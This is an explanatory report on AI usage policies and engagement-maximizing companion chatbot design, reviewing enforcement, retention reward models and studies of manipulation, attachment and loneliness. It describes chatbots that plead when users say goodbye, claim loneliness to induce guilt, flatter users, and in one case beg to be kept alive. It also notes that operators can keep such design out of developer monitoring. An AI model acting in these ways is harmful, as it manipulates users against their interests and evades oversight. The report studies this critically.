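# AI usage policies and engagement-maximizing design: what model developers forbid the companies that build on their models

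## Who writes the rules for apps built on AI models, and what kinds of rule there are

An AI usage policy is a contractual list of what a company forbids its customers to do with its AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and most of their competitors publish one. These policies bind both the people who chat with the companies' own assistants and the many businesses that build products on the same models, from homework tutors to AI companions. The companies forbid many uses, such as sexual material involving minors, encouragement of suicide, weapons design, fraud, malware and interference in elections. They seldom mention products designed to keep people talking for as long as possible or to make them emotionally dependent on a chatbot. Some policies contain general bans on manipulation that might cover such products, and lawmakers in several places have begun to regulate these products directly.

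### From developer to operator to end user

A developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains a model and sells access to it. An operator is a business that builds a product on that model, such as a bank's help desk or a companion app, which mainly offers an ongoing friendship or romance with an AI character. The end user is the person who uses the product, often without knowing whose model it runs on. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* does not require operators to tell users which model they are talking to.

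The operator's software reaches the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets it send text to the developer's servers and get text back. When a user types a message, the operator's server typically adds the earlier conversation and a set of standing instructions, called the system prompt, and sends it all to the developer. The operator's app then displays the model's reply. The operator uses the system prompt to give the model a character, or persona, such as a mortgage adviser who discusses only mortgages or a retired sea captain who remembers the user's birthday.

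Users rarely see these instructions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, notes that users may be unaware of them and may have different goals from the operator's. (OpenAI calls the operator a "developer" and the instructions a "developer message.") When the operator and the user want different things, the model should follow the operator, within limits that OpenAI sets. OpenAI gives operators this latitude because it trusts that those who impose overly restrictive rules on their users will be less competitive in an open market. That is a fair expectation for apps that frustrate people, but competition is a much weaker safeguard against apps that people find hard to leave, because the market may reward those apps.

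OpenAI's Model Spec is separate from its usage policies. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec describes the model, while the usage policies set out how people should use it. It also mentions the company's commitment to optimize the model's responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". That commitment covers OpenAI's own conduct, not that of an operator who wants more time on site.

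### How the policy binds the operator

A usage policy binds an operator through the contract the operator accepts to use the API. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* let a customer use the model to power products for its own users if the customer and those users comply with the Usage Policy. The customer must cooperate with reasonable requests for information about how it uses the model, and Anthropic may suspend access if it reasonably believes that the customer or any one of its users is breaking the policy. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's *Services Agreement* is structured similarly and makes the operator responsible for everything end users do through its app.

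An operator can lose money as well as access, because it must defend Anthropic against outside claims that arise from a breach of the Usage Policy. OpenAI makes the operator cover claims related to its application even if the operator broke no rule. These contracts mention end users mainly as people who must also obey the policy. The developer holds the power to enforce it against an operator.

According to the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), the company stopped making operators wait for approval in October 2022 and stopped making them register their applications that November, when it switched to a mix of automated and manual monitoring. The version in force since November 20, 2026 requires prior approval for services that give third parties direct access to OpenAI's models, but not for an app just because it uses a model. A new companion app can therefore launch before anyone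 at OpenAI has looked at it.

Model developers mostly monitor text. Google's *Abuse monitoring* page describes automated systems that scan API traffic for violations such as hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. Human reviewers may look at projects that consistently seem suspicious, and Google keeps prompts, their context and the model's outputs for 55 days for this purpose. If an operator breaks the rules, Google may email it, temporarily limit its use, suspend its access or, as a last resort, close its account.

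OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for operators, explains that the company sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. An organization whose requests repeatedly reach the high-risk thresholds gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days, the organization loses access to the model. OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that operators attach an identifier to each of their users, so that it can block one user without cutting off the whole app. For now, it blocks individual users only for suspicious activity in biology and chemistry. Anthropic may also warn an operator, or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate the operator's access.

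### Content rules, use rules and design rules

The rules in these policies differ in the evidence needed to check compliance. A content rule limits what a model's output may contain. For instance, Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans generating or distributing content that "facilitates self-harm". A reviewer or an automated classifier can apply that rule by examining the output.

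A use rule concerns the purpose or sector that a model serves. For example, OpenAI forbids using its services for real-money gambling. To enforce this kind of rule, a reviewer has to know what the business does. Reading the output helps less, because a message that deals a hand of blackjack looks the same whether or not the chips are worth money.

A design rule tells an operator how it must or must not build its product. For example, Anthropic requires every consumer-facing chatbot to disclose that it is an AI, at least at the start of each chat session or in the product's interface. The model's messages alone may not show whether an operator has complied, because the notice may appear in an on-screen banner that never passes through the API.

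All three companies mix these kinds of rule, so calling usage policies "content-focused" describes only a tendency. Google has a rule about how to build a system, which bars automated decisions that materially damage people's rights in fields such as employment and healthcare unless a human supervises them. OpenAI has a similar requirement for high-stakes actions, alongside its bans on particular content. Anthropic's policy, which the company describes as focused on how people use its products, prohibits both erotic chats and predictive policing.

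The tendency is stronger in the tools than in the written rules. OpenAI offers operators a free moderation service that sorts text and images into 13 categories, which cover harassment, hate, illicit advice, self-harm, sexual content and violence, but not manipulation or dependence. *Safety best practices*, OpenAI's general advice to operators, recommends testing against hostile inputs, human review of outputs and a way for users to report problems. It has no advice on notifications, session length or rewards.

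### What counts as engagement-maximizing design, and as dependence

Engagement-maximizing design means building or tuning a product chiefly to increase how long and how often people use it. A common measure is retention, the share of users who come back after a given number of days. The definition includes "chiefly" because nearly every business wants its customers to return. A language tutoring app, for example, may have high retention because its users are learning Spanish. The term is meant for operators who would seek more use even when it does the user no good.

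A user is emotionally dependent on a chatbot when they rely on it for emotional needs so much that it displaces other people or impairs daily life. A product designed to increase engagement may leave most users unharmed, and people may become dependent on a product that nobody designed for that purpose.

Researchers define dependence differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes intense emotional need and craving, an unhealthy pattern of submission, self-deception and persistent negative feelings. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) distinguishes dependence from "problematic use", which covers preoccupation, withdrawal symptoms, loss of control and using the chatbot to change one's mood. A questionnaire in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) includes items on fear of losing the emotional connection with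 an AI, guilt about neglecting it and the wish to soothe its negative emotions.

Severe cases seem to be uncommon among users of general assistants. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites OpenAI's finding that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week show signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment. Most people don't use ChatGPT for companionship, so this figure is a poor guide to the rate on companion apps. Emotional dependence can also be an unhappy experience. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of AI companionship, it appeared alongside some relational harm 25 times, and alongside negative emotions in particular 10 times. One participant felt sad about venting to an AI "because it feels like I have no one else".

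Warmth is different from dependence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI models, does not count gratitude, good rapport or even the disclosure of trauma as emotional attachment unless the user also depends emotionally on the replies or talks of a relationship. A cold manner evidently does not guarantee safety from dependence, so banning friendliness may not prevent it. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a randomized study, heavy users of chatbots that kept more professional distance showed more emotional dependence than heavy users of less distant ones. This is an association at high levels of use, and people already prone to dependence may simply use any chatbot a lot.

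A habit is different from dependence if the user would endorse it on reflection. The young adults in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) reported behavior that did not fit some current conceptions of AI dependence, particularly regarding time spent. Other research cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that signs of emotional dependence rise with heavy use. Hours of use can therefore help identify dependence, but a rule that capped hours would also restrict users who are content with their use.

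Deception means giving someone a false belief. A chatbot can identify itself as a machine at every login, make no false claims, and still be very hard to stop using. A duty to disclose is therefore useful, but it does not by itself prevent engagement-maximizing design.

### An invented companion app

Suppose an operator launches a companion app for adults only. The app is invented, though nothing in it would be hard to build. It tells users that it is an AI, bars sexual content, and refers anyone in a crisis to a helpline. The operator has also set up the persona to do four things:

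- (a) plead when the user says goodbye;
- (b) message users who have been away;
- (c) give rewards at unpredictable times;
- (d) say that it is lonely without them.

Read one at a time, as a moderator or a classifier would read them, the messages contain no harassment, hate, illicit advice, self-harm, sexual content or violence. When the user types at eleven at night that it is time for bed, the persona replies, "Already? Stay five more minutes, I was enjoying this." Three days later it sends a notification that reads, "How did the interview go? I keep wondering." One evening it shares a secret from its invented childhood that it has withheld for a week, and on another it remarks that the days are long when nobody comes by. A human friend might send any of these messages, and most people would be glad to get the one about the interview.

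The remark about loneliness comes closest to breaking an ordinary rule, because it may well be false. But the user knows that a machine is playing a character, and developers allow some fiction. Anthropic, for example, exempts clearly disclosed fiction from its ban on impersonation. The remark is a problem because it invites the user to feel guilty and want to offer comfort, feelings that researchers have included in their questionnaires on bonding with AI.

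The app is worrying because it makes the same plea every night and gives rewards just often enough to make checking worthwhile. The model developer may never see part of this pattern. The instructions to plead and to claim loneliness would probably be in the system prompt, which is sent to the developer's servers with the conversation, so a reviewer who opened the prompt could read them. But code on the operator's own server can decide when to contact an absent user and randomly choose when to release a reward, in which case the developer would see only a request for a friendly greeting.

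Four questions bring out how a developer's usage policy would treat an app like this one.

1. Does the policy name engagement or dependence?
2. If it does not, does a general clause cover them? The likeliest candidate is a manipulation clause, meaning a general ban on manipulating people or exploiting their vulnerabilities.
3. Whom does the policy protect? Special rules for minors do nothing for the users of an app that admits only adults.
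4. Could the developer detect a breach?

The 13 moderation categories understate what can be detected. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* lists "emotional reliance" among the types of disallowed content for which the company tests its own model. The score, where higher is better, rose from 0.507 for the August version of GPT-5 to 0.976 for the October version. OpenAI cautions that the tests are new and that their error rates do not represent average traffic. Even so, the company evidently believes it can recognize a reply that fosters unhealthy reliance, although it has not added the category to the moderation service it offers operators. Such a test might well detect the pleading at bedtime, but it would miss the random timing of the rewards, because no single reply shows that pattern.

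## What retention-driven chatbots do to their users: four studies

The operator of a companion app can record which replies keep people typing and then train software to pick similar ones. Chai Research, the company behind a popular app for chatting with AI characters, described a method for this in 2023. Since then, researchers have tested how companion apps respond when users say goodbye, whether people who chat for longer are more dependent, and how a month of talking to a warmer or colder model affects users. Their results support some worries about engagement-maximizing design much better than others.

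### How an app learns what keeps people chatting

Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, began with GPT-J 6B, an open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download and run. They trained it further on novels and other literature, because ordinary dialogue data had made its replies bland. They then added a second, much smaller model, called a reward model, to score the chatbot's replies. The method has four steps:

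1. Take past conversations and label each of the chatbot's replies by what the user did next. In the simplest version, a reply gets a 1 if the user wrote back and a 0 if the conversation ended there.
2. Train the reward model on millions of these replies, each with the conversation that led up to it, until it can estimate how likely a new reply is to earn a 1.
3. When a user sends a message, have the chatbot draft four different replies.
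4. Send the user the draft with the highest score and discard the rest.

The reward model estimates R(r) = P(y = 1 | r, h), where r is a possible reply, h is the conversation so far and y is the label. The app sends the reply with the highest R.

Suppose a user writes, "Long day. I think I'm done." The chatbot might draft four possible replies: a plain good night, some advice about sleep, a joke, and a question about what made the day so long. If past users usually answered questions and seldom answered a good night, the reward model will score the question higher, even if nobody at the company decided that the app should discourage people from going to bed.

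The method saves money on labeling, because users label the data by continuing the conversation or leaving. Chai had 50 million partial conversations to learn from. Drafting eight replies instead of four lengthened conversations by a further 7% but doubled the computation, and Chai found that one extra second of delay shortened conversations by 3%. Because the method leaves the chatbot itself unchanged, an operator that rents a model through an API could request four replies to every message and score them on its own server. The model's developer would see all four replies but not which one the user received or why.

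Chai measured the results with A/B tests, in which it randomly gave some users the chatbot with a reward model and others the same chatbot without one. A reward model trained on 12 million replies increased the average number of messages that users sent per conversation by about 51%. In a longer test, the company followed new users for thirty days and compared three reward models:

| What the reward model predicts | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
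|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that prolonged conversations the most did the least to bring users back a month later. Much of the gain in retention came from avoiding replies that users disliked enough to press the "retry" button, which is hard to object to. Training for retention can therefore make a chatbot better without making it clingy.

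The study cannot show which of these Chai's users got. Irvine and colleagues assumed that people talk longer and return more often to a chatbot they find captivating, so they treated longer conversations and higher retention as signs of success. They did not measure mood, loneliness or dependence. They reported only relative gains, so a 30% improvement could mean that thirteen in every hundred new users came back on day 30 instead of ten. The company was testing its own product, and the paper reads like a draft, with an "X" in place of a few percentages (none of them quoted here). GPT-J is tiny by current standards, although the method would work with a larger model.

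### What happens when the user says goodbye

People may keep talking to a chatbot because they are enjoying themselves, or because the app makes it awkward to stop. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tried to tell these apart by looking at the moment when a user tries to leave. Users said goodbye in 23% of real conversations with Cleverbot and 12% of those with Flourish, and the rate passed 50% among some of the longest conversations. Software can easily detect a farewell such as "gtg" or "talk to you later" and respond to it.

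The researchers first audited six companion apps. They had GPT-4o play a user, exchange four messages with a character and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. Two of the researchers checked the replies for emotional manipulation. They found it in 59% of the replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai. The average for these five apps was 37.4%. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellbeing app owned by a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies.

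Chai, whose makers had published the retention method two years earlier, had the lowest rate of the five. Perhaps its reward model scored pleading low because it annoys people, or perhaps the company had changed its system by then. The audit can't show why the rate was low. It also can't show who was responsible for the replies, since on several of the apps the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, many of which are created by users. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behavior came from training, from the companies' instructions or from some side effect of either.

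They sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics, then tested five of them in an experiment. 1,161 American adults chatted for fifteen minutes with "Jessie", a companion the researchers had built on GPT-4, and then said goodbye. Jessie answered with either a neutral goodbye or one of the five tactics, using lines from the real apps. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 other adults read a similar exchange from a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

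| Jessie's reply | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average time stayed after the goodbye | Average messages sent after the goodbye | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |
| Presses the user for an answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
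| Offers "one more thing" before they go | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretends to hold the user back by the arm | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Ignores the goodbye | 3% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

(The shares add up to more than 100%, evidently because some replies used more than one tactic.)

All five tactics kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral goodbye did. The researchers' headline figure, an increase in engagement of "up to 14x", is accurate for the number of messages but sounds more dramatic than it is, because people who got a neutral goodbye sent almost none. The tactic that kept people longest added about 80 seconds.

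The reasons people stayed are more worrying than how long they stayed. Participants rated how they had felt just after Jessie's reply. Curiosity explained the extra engagement when Jessie held something back, and anger explained some of the extra messages under all five tactics. Enjoyment did not explain the extra engagement under any of them. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people wrote back, and in three quarters of them the person restated that they were leaving. Many were simply being polite. One participant reassured the chatbot, "You have been more than enough," after it had pleaded repeatedly.

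In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply worked as well after a five-minute chat as after a fifteen-minute one. It made people more curious, but they didn't expect to enjoy continuing any more than people who got a neutral goodbye did. So Chai's assumption fails, at least in this case. People kept talking, and an app that learned from their behavior would have counted the reply as a success.

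People who read the needy or coercive replies were much more inclined to quit the app and to warn others about it, which gives operators a reason to avoid those tactics. The "one more thing" reply kept people longest. They recognized it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but it made them no more likely to want to quit. Competition between apps may well favor this tactic, even though it would discourage the crudest ones.

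These experiments have a few weaknesses. The researchers told participants when to say goodbye, so some may not have wanted to leave yet, and nobody had known Jessie for more than 15 minutes. The people who rated their intention to quit had only read an exchange, and people do not always do what they say they would. The researchers did not check how anyone felt the next day. They showed that a chatbot can delay someone's exit without making the conversation more enjoyable, which is a real but small harm when it happens once.

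### Time spent, loneliness and dependence

Repeated delays would matter more if longer use made people lonelier or more dependent. The best-known attempt to find out is the OpenAI and MIT Media Lab trial mentioned earlier, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three ways of talking (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) with three kinds of conversation (open-ended, personal or non-personal). Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

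The engaging voice increased use to an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text. For a given amount of time, however, people who used either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. These differences were about a tenth of a point or less on scales of four or five points. They are also a little hard to interpret, because they hold time constant when the voices themselves led people to talk for longer. Still, a feature can evidently make a chatbot more engaging without making its users more dependent for the same amount of use. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but less dependent.

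The most quoted finding is that people who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, and reported more problematic use. This held after Fang and colleagues adjusted for how people had scored at the start. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to heavy or light use. Everyone had to use the chatbot for five minutes and could then choose whether to continue. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and turned to ChatGPT as a result, and adjusting for their loneliness at the start would not account for this. Heavy use may well cause dependence, but this trial can't separate that effect from dependence causing heavy use.

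Even the "heavy" use in this study was light compared with that of someone who has an AI partner. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely above the minimum, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes. Dependence was also low at the start, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week. Several of the researchers worked at OpenAI, and they tested a general assistant, not an app that sells companionship. People who had used companion apps before tended to be more dependent by the end, but this is another association and doesn't show that the apps caused the dependence.

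The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. Loneliness and socializing both fell slightly over the month across all conditions, and Fang and colleagues note that the holidays or the time of year could explain this.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, addressed part of this problem by randomly assigning 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, saw more people in person and spent more time socializing. The difference in loneliness persisted two weeks after they resumed using AI.

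This is causal evidence that ordinary AI use can make people lonelier, but it is not overwhelming (p = 0.03 for the first difference in loneliness), and participants knew whether they had given up AI. It does not show that manipulative design is to blame. About 84% of the participants used AI mostly for productivity, and during their two weeks off they asked other people for help they would otherwise have sought from ChatGPT. If a chatbot makes people lonelier because it is more convenient than a colleague, removing every plea and notification would not solve the problem.

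### What a warmer model does over a month

Chatbots also differ in how much they act like a friend. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied this directly in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, using a technique that works rather like a dial. They worked mainly at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI.

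A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers. The researchers took thousands of pairs of replies, in which one reply sought a relationship with the user and the other avoided it. From these they learned another list of numbers, called a steering vector, for the open-weight model Llama-3.1-70B. Adding this vector to the activations at one layer makes relationship-seeking replies more likely. If the original activations are h and the steering vector is v, the altered model uses h + λv, where λ sets the strength of the effect. At λ = +1 the model jokes, describes its own feelings, claims to have had experiences and expresses interest in getting closer to the user. At λ = –1 it is cold and formal, and at 0 it behaves as normal. Users can't easily override the setting by asking the model to be friendlier, which is an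 advantage over a written instruction.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to one of five versions, with λ at –1, –0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. They talked for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either their emotional lives or British politics, and gave half of them a model that remembered earlier conversations. A further 1,506 people talked to a model once and answered questions again a month later. The two groups totalled 3,534 participants, many more than in the OpenAI and MIT trial.

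In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking models (λ above 0) 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the relationship-avoiding ones (λ below 0). By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as people tired of the relationship-seeking models and got used to the relationship-avoiding ones. They never found the relationship-seeking models more helpful.

The results for attachment were different. Averaged over the month, people with relationship-seeking models scored 6 points higher on sadness that the week's conversations were over, 10 points higher on feeling understood and about 3 points higher on reliance. They were also more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future. Over the four weeks, they grew sadder at parting but felt less understood. Kirk and colleagues compare this to a pattern from addiction research, in which people keep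 wanting something after they have come to like it less.

About 23% of individual participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. That figure includes people who used cold models, so warmth was far from the only cause. About one more person developed the pattern for every 23 who had a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, or for every 11 who discussed emotional matters with a warm model instead of politics with a cold one. The classification mainly reflects whether each person's ratings rose or fell, so it is an early warning sign and not a diagnosis of dependence.

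This attachment had no measurable effect on wellbeing. The researchers combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general wellbeing into two scores, one for emotional health and one for social health. Users of warm and cold models differed by 0.00 standard deviations in emotional health (95% confidence interval –0.05 to 0.05) and by 0.04 in social health. Intervals this narrow make a large average effect over four weeks unlikely. People felt slightly better straight after talking to a warm model, but this benefit shrank over the month. People who discussed their emotions ended up with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who argued about politics.

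Attachment peaked at λ = 0.5, and the most effusive setting put people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they had become steadily more relationship-seeking. The median model from 2025 matched a λ of about 0.28, not far below the peak for attachment. If they are right, an operator may not need to change a standard model much to make people attached to it. Memory of earlier conversations made little difference to most outcomes, even though participants clearly noticed it.

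There are several reasons to be cautious about the null result on wellbeing, most importantly that the researchers fixed the length of the conversations. If a warm model does harm by tempting people to talk for three hours instead of seeing their friends, a trial that limits everyone to ten minutes won't detect it. The participants were also ordinary adults, not people in crisis. The researchers compared warm models mainly with cold ones, so some of the effect on attachment may come from the coldness. Much of the growth in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose their chatbot.

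The steering vector changed many things at once, including how far the model agreed with people. On a test of sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or flattery, the model's score rose from 37% to 89% as the researchers increased the steering strength from –1.5 to +1.5. Agreement may do damage by itself. One study in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) divided 1,400 American adults into four groups. Three groups discussed personal problems with a sycophantic, challenging or neutral AI for three weeks, and the fourth had no AI sessions. The sycophantic AI made dealing with other people feel like harder work. Unlike the OpenAI and MIT trial, this one included a no-AI group, but its prompts deliberately concerned questionable decisions, such as ending a friendship, where flattery would be most likely to mislead.

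### When companions help

Some people do feel less lonely after talking to an AI companion. The three researchers who studied goodbyes had found this earlier, with Stefano Puntoni, in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024). In one experiment, people who had just talked to a companion scored 25.6 on loneliness, compared with 36.9 for a control group. This difference of 0.4 standard deviations is considerable for a single conversation. The researchers attribute the effect to people feeling heard.

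There is also some evidence that Flourish, the app that never tried to keep users from leaving when they said goodbye, benefits them over a longer period. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomized trial at several institutions, reports improvements in wellbeing across a semester and describes the evidence as preliminary. When researchers asked participants about their experience with the app, 58% mentioned better wellbeing unprompted.

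It is less clear whether companions reduce loneliness for longer than an evening. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which 296 first-year students spent two weeks texting a fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI or writing one sentence a day in a journal. The chatbot improved students' moods more than the journal did, but only the students who texted another person became less lonely. The chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students were less inclined to offer it support in return. The study's lead author, Ruo-Ning Li, suspects that people need to give care as well as receive it.

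Companion chatbots may also be less habit-forming than their critics fear. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), people either talked to a companion chatbot or played word games such as Wordle every day for three weeks. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of the research, the word games proved more habit-forming at a follow-up four weeks later. The study had only 183 participants and compared companions with games that can themselves be habit-forming, so it doesn't prove that companions are harmless, but it does count against the idea that they are inherently addictive.

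Surveys of people who use chatbots in their own way tend to find worse outcomes. Folk and Dunn surveyed 2,149 adults over a year and concluded that people who turn to a chatbot out of loneliness may end up lonelier, according to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness study finds*. PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers studied more than 1,000 Character.AI users and found lower wellbeing among those who used it intensely and had few friends or relatives to confide in. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) also links sustained companionship with lower wellbeing, through reduced contact with other people. These findings are all associations, and lonely people have an obvious reason to seek out a companion.

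Differences in study design help reconcile the positive and negative findings. Most of the clear benefits appear within minutes, often when using a chatbot is compared with doing very little. The disappointing results come from trials that last for weeks or compare a chatbot with a person. The comparison with a person may not be relevant to someone who has nobody to text. Elizabeth Dunn, a senior author of the trial with students, suggests that companions could still be valuable for more isolated people, such as elderly adults. If so, a rule that simply made companions less available would take a benefit away from the people who have the fewest alternatives.

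### Which harms and which tactics have evidence behind them

The experiments establish two harms from design. A chatbot can keep people in a conversation after they have said they want to leave, without making it more enjoyable. A relationship-seeking model can make people more attached to it over a month without improving their wellbeing. There is also good evidence that using AI at all can make people somewhat lonelier. Heavy use is associated with emotional dependence, and months of AI companionship with lower wellbeing, but neither link has been shown to be causal. None of the four main studies could test whether engagement-maximizing design causes severe harm in vulnerable people, because none recruited such people or followed anyone for longer than about a month.

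Of the four tactics in the invented companion app, researchers have directly tested only (a), pleading when the user says goodbye. It makes people stay longer. Nobody has tested whether hearing such pleas every night makes people dependent.

Researchers have partly tested (d), claims of loneliness. Jessie's line "I exist solely for you, remember?" is close to such a claim. It kept people in the conversation for an extra 26 seconds but made them far more inclined to quit. The line did not work through guilt, and De Freitas and colleagues had doubted that anyone would feel guilty about leaving a chatbot they had met fifteen minutes earlier. A persona that someone has talked to every night for a year might make them feel guiltier. The trials with the steering vector included simulated emotion, but mixed it with humor, self-disclosure and other kinds of warmth.

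None of these studies tests (b), messages to users who have been away. Some of the researchers contacted their participants between sessions. Guingrich and Graziano, for example, sent reminders to keep people in the study, but they sent them to both groups, so we can't tell what effect the reminders had.

These studies also did not test (c), rewards at unpredictable times. The "one more thing" reply exploits curiosity, but it offers its reward immediately and only once. A proper test would give two groups the same rewards, one on a fixed schedule and the other on a random one, and compare how often people came back and how they felt about it. An operator could already run this test on its own users. Until someone does, the case against random rewards in companion apps rests on analogies with products such as slot machines.

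## OpenAI: from restricting companion bots to a general ban on manipulation

OpenAI restricted companion apps before researchers had run any of these experiments. In 2021 it refused to approve romantic chatbots and set a very high bar for chatbots meant as friends. Its usage policy of November 2026 contains a general ban on manipulating people and exploiting their vulnerabilities, but does not mention companions. The ban may or may not cover an app designed to be hard to leave.

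### Approval before launch

For most of 2021, programmers had to join a waiting list to use OpenAI's language model GPT-3, and needed the company's permission to release anything they built with it. OpenAI reviewed each app case by case before it went live, according to the programming guide *Exploring GPT-3* (Tingiris, 2021). An app counted as live once more than five people used it, and OpenAI could revoke the access of anyone who skipped the review, according to Packt's *Going live*.

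In its review form, OpenAI asked operators for a short video of each feature, showing at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input. It also asked who their customers were and what precautions they took, such as content filters, limits on use or human review. It typically replied within two business days.

OpenAI called its rules for operators the "use case guidelines" until November 2021. In *Safety guidance*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a programmer quoted the part about companions. The guidelines prohibited "flirtatious, romantic, sexual" chatbots. They allowed friendship bots with open-ended topics only if the operator could meet a very high standard, for instance by reliably keeping the conversation to a few named subjects. OpenAI occasionally approved social chatbots that did not offer companionship, but it discouraged even those.

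In another thread (*using GPT-3*), a developer reported that OpenAI had approved an open-ended friendship bot after the developer wrote fixed replies for certain topics and made offensive answers very rare. Others in the thread wondered about Replika, which charged for a "romantic" upgrade. They pointed to a talk in which its founder described using GPT-3 for one reply in five. If they were right, OpenAI may not have applied its rule on romance evenly.

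OpenAI's documentation gave several reasons for restricting chatbots. A reply in *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots* listed false information in emergencies, prejudice, distress, incitement to violence, and damage by machines connected to a model. "Distress" covered things like encouraging gambling or self-harm, or hurting someone's self-esteem. The reasons did not include dependence. One developer objected that none of these reasons explained the ban on romance, and suspected that OpenAI simply wanted to avoid bad publicity.

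One forum post, with no named author or date, did mention attachment. It answered no to the question *Is it allowed if I use the API for an open-ended Conversational AI?*, because "the risks are too high for people becoming attached", misusing the chatbot or straying into medical or legal advice. The answer may come from the FAQ to OpenAI's guidelines, since a reply in *Safety guidance* referred to that FAQ on the same subject, but this is a guess, and the answer can be attributed only to the forum. If OpenAI wrote it, the company once considered attachment a reason to refuse open-ended chatbots altogether.

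These were mostly use rules, which excluded types of app regardless of how well an operator had designed them. The review form had no questions about notifications, rewards or what a bot would say when someone tried to leave. At least one design rule banned misleading users into believing that a human had written the responses, as quoted in a reply to Harish in *Is mention of OpenAI/GPT-3 mandatory for an approved app*.

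### Project December

The most widely reported dispute of this period concerned Project December, a website where people could talk to chatbots or design their own. Jason Rohrer, an independent game designer, opened it in 2020. Fagone (2021) reports in *The Jessica Simulation*, a *San Francisco Chronicle* article, that Rohrer was using a GPT-3 login that a Twitter follower had sent him and that he was not supposed to have.

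Users paid $5 for 1,000 credits and spent some of them on each bot. When a bot's credits ran out, it "died" and the site erased its memory. One of the built-in bots, Samantha, was a friendly companion modeled on the AI assistant in the film *Her*.

In September 2020 Joshua Barbeau, a 33-year-old Canadian writer, gave the site a short description of his fiancée, Jessica Pereira, who had died eight years earlier, and a few of her old messages. He talked to the resulting bot for ten hours, then returned to it for short conversations over several months. He felt calmer and more optimistic, and partly credited the bot. One of Jessica's sisters doubted that this was a healthy way to cope, and asked whether someone who lost access to such an AI would have to grieve all over again.

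Some of Samantha's behavior resembles the tactics that researchers later found in companion apps. Barbeau thought she was too clingy, and she begged him to save her life when her credits were running out. But the site limited use by not letting anyone add credits to a bot after the chat had begun. Barbeau could not respond to Samantha's pleas by buying more time with her, and he rationed his conversations with the Jessica bot to make it last.

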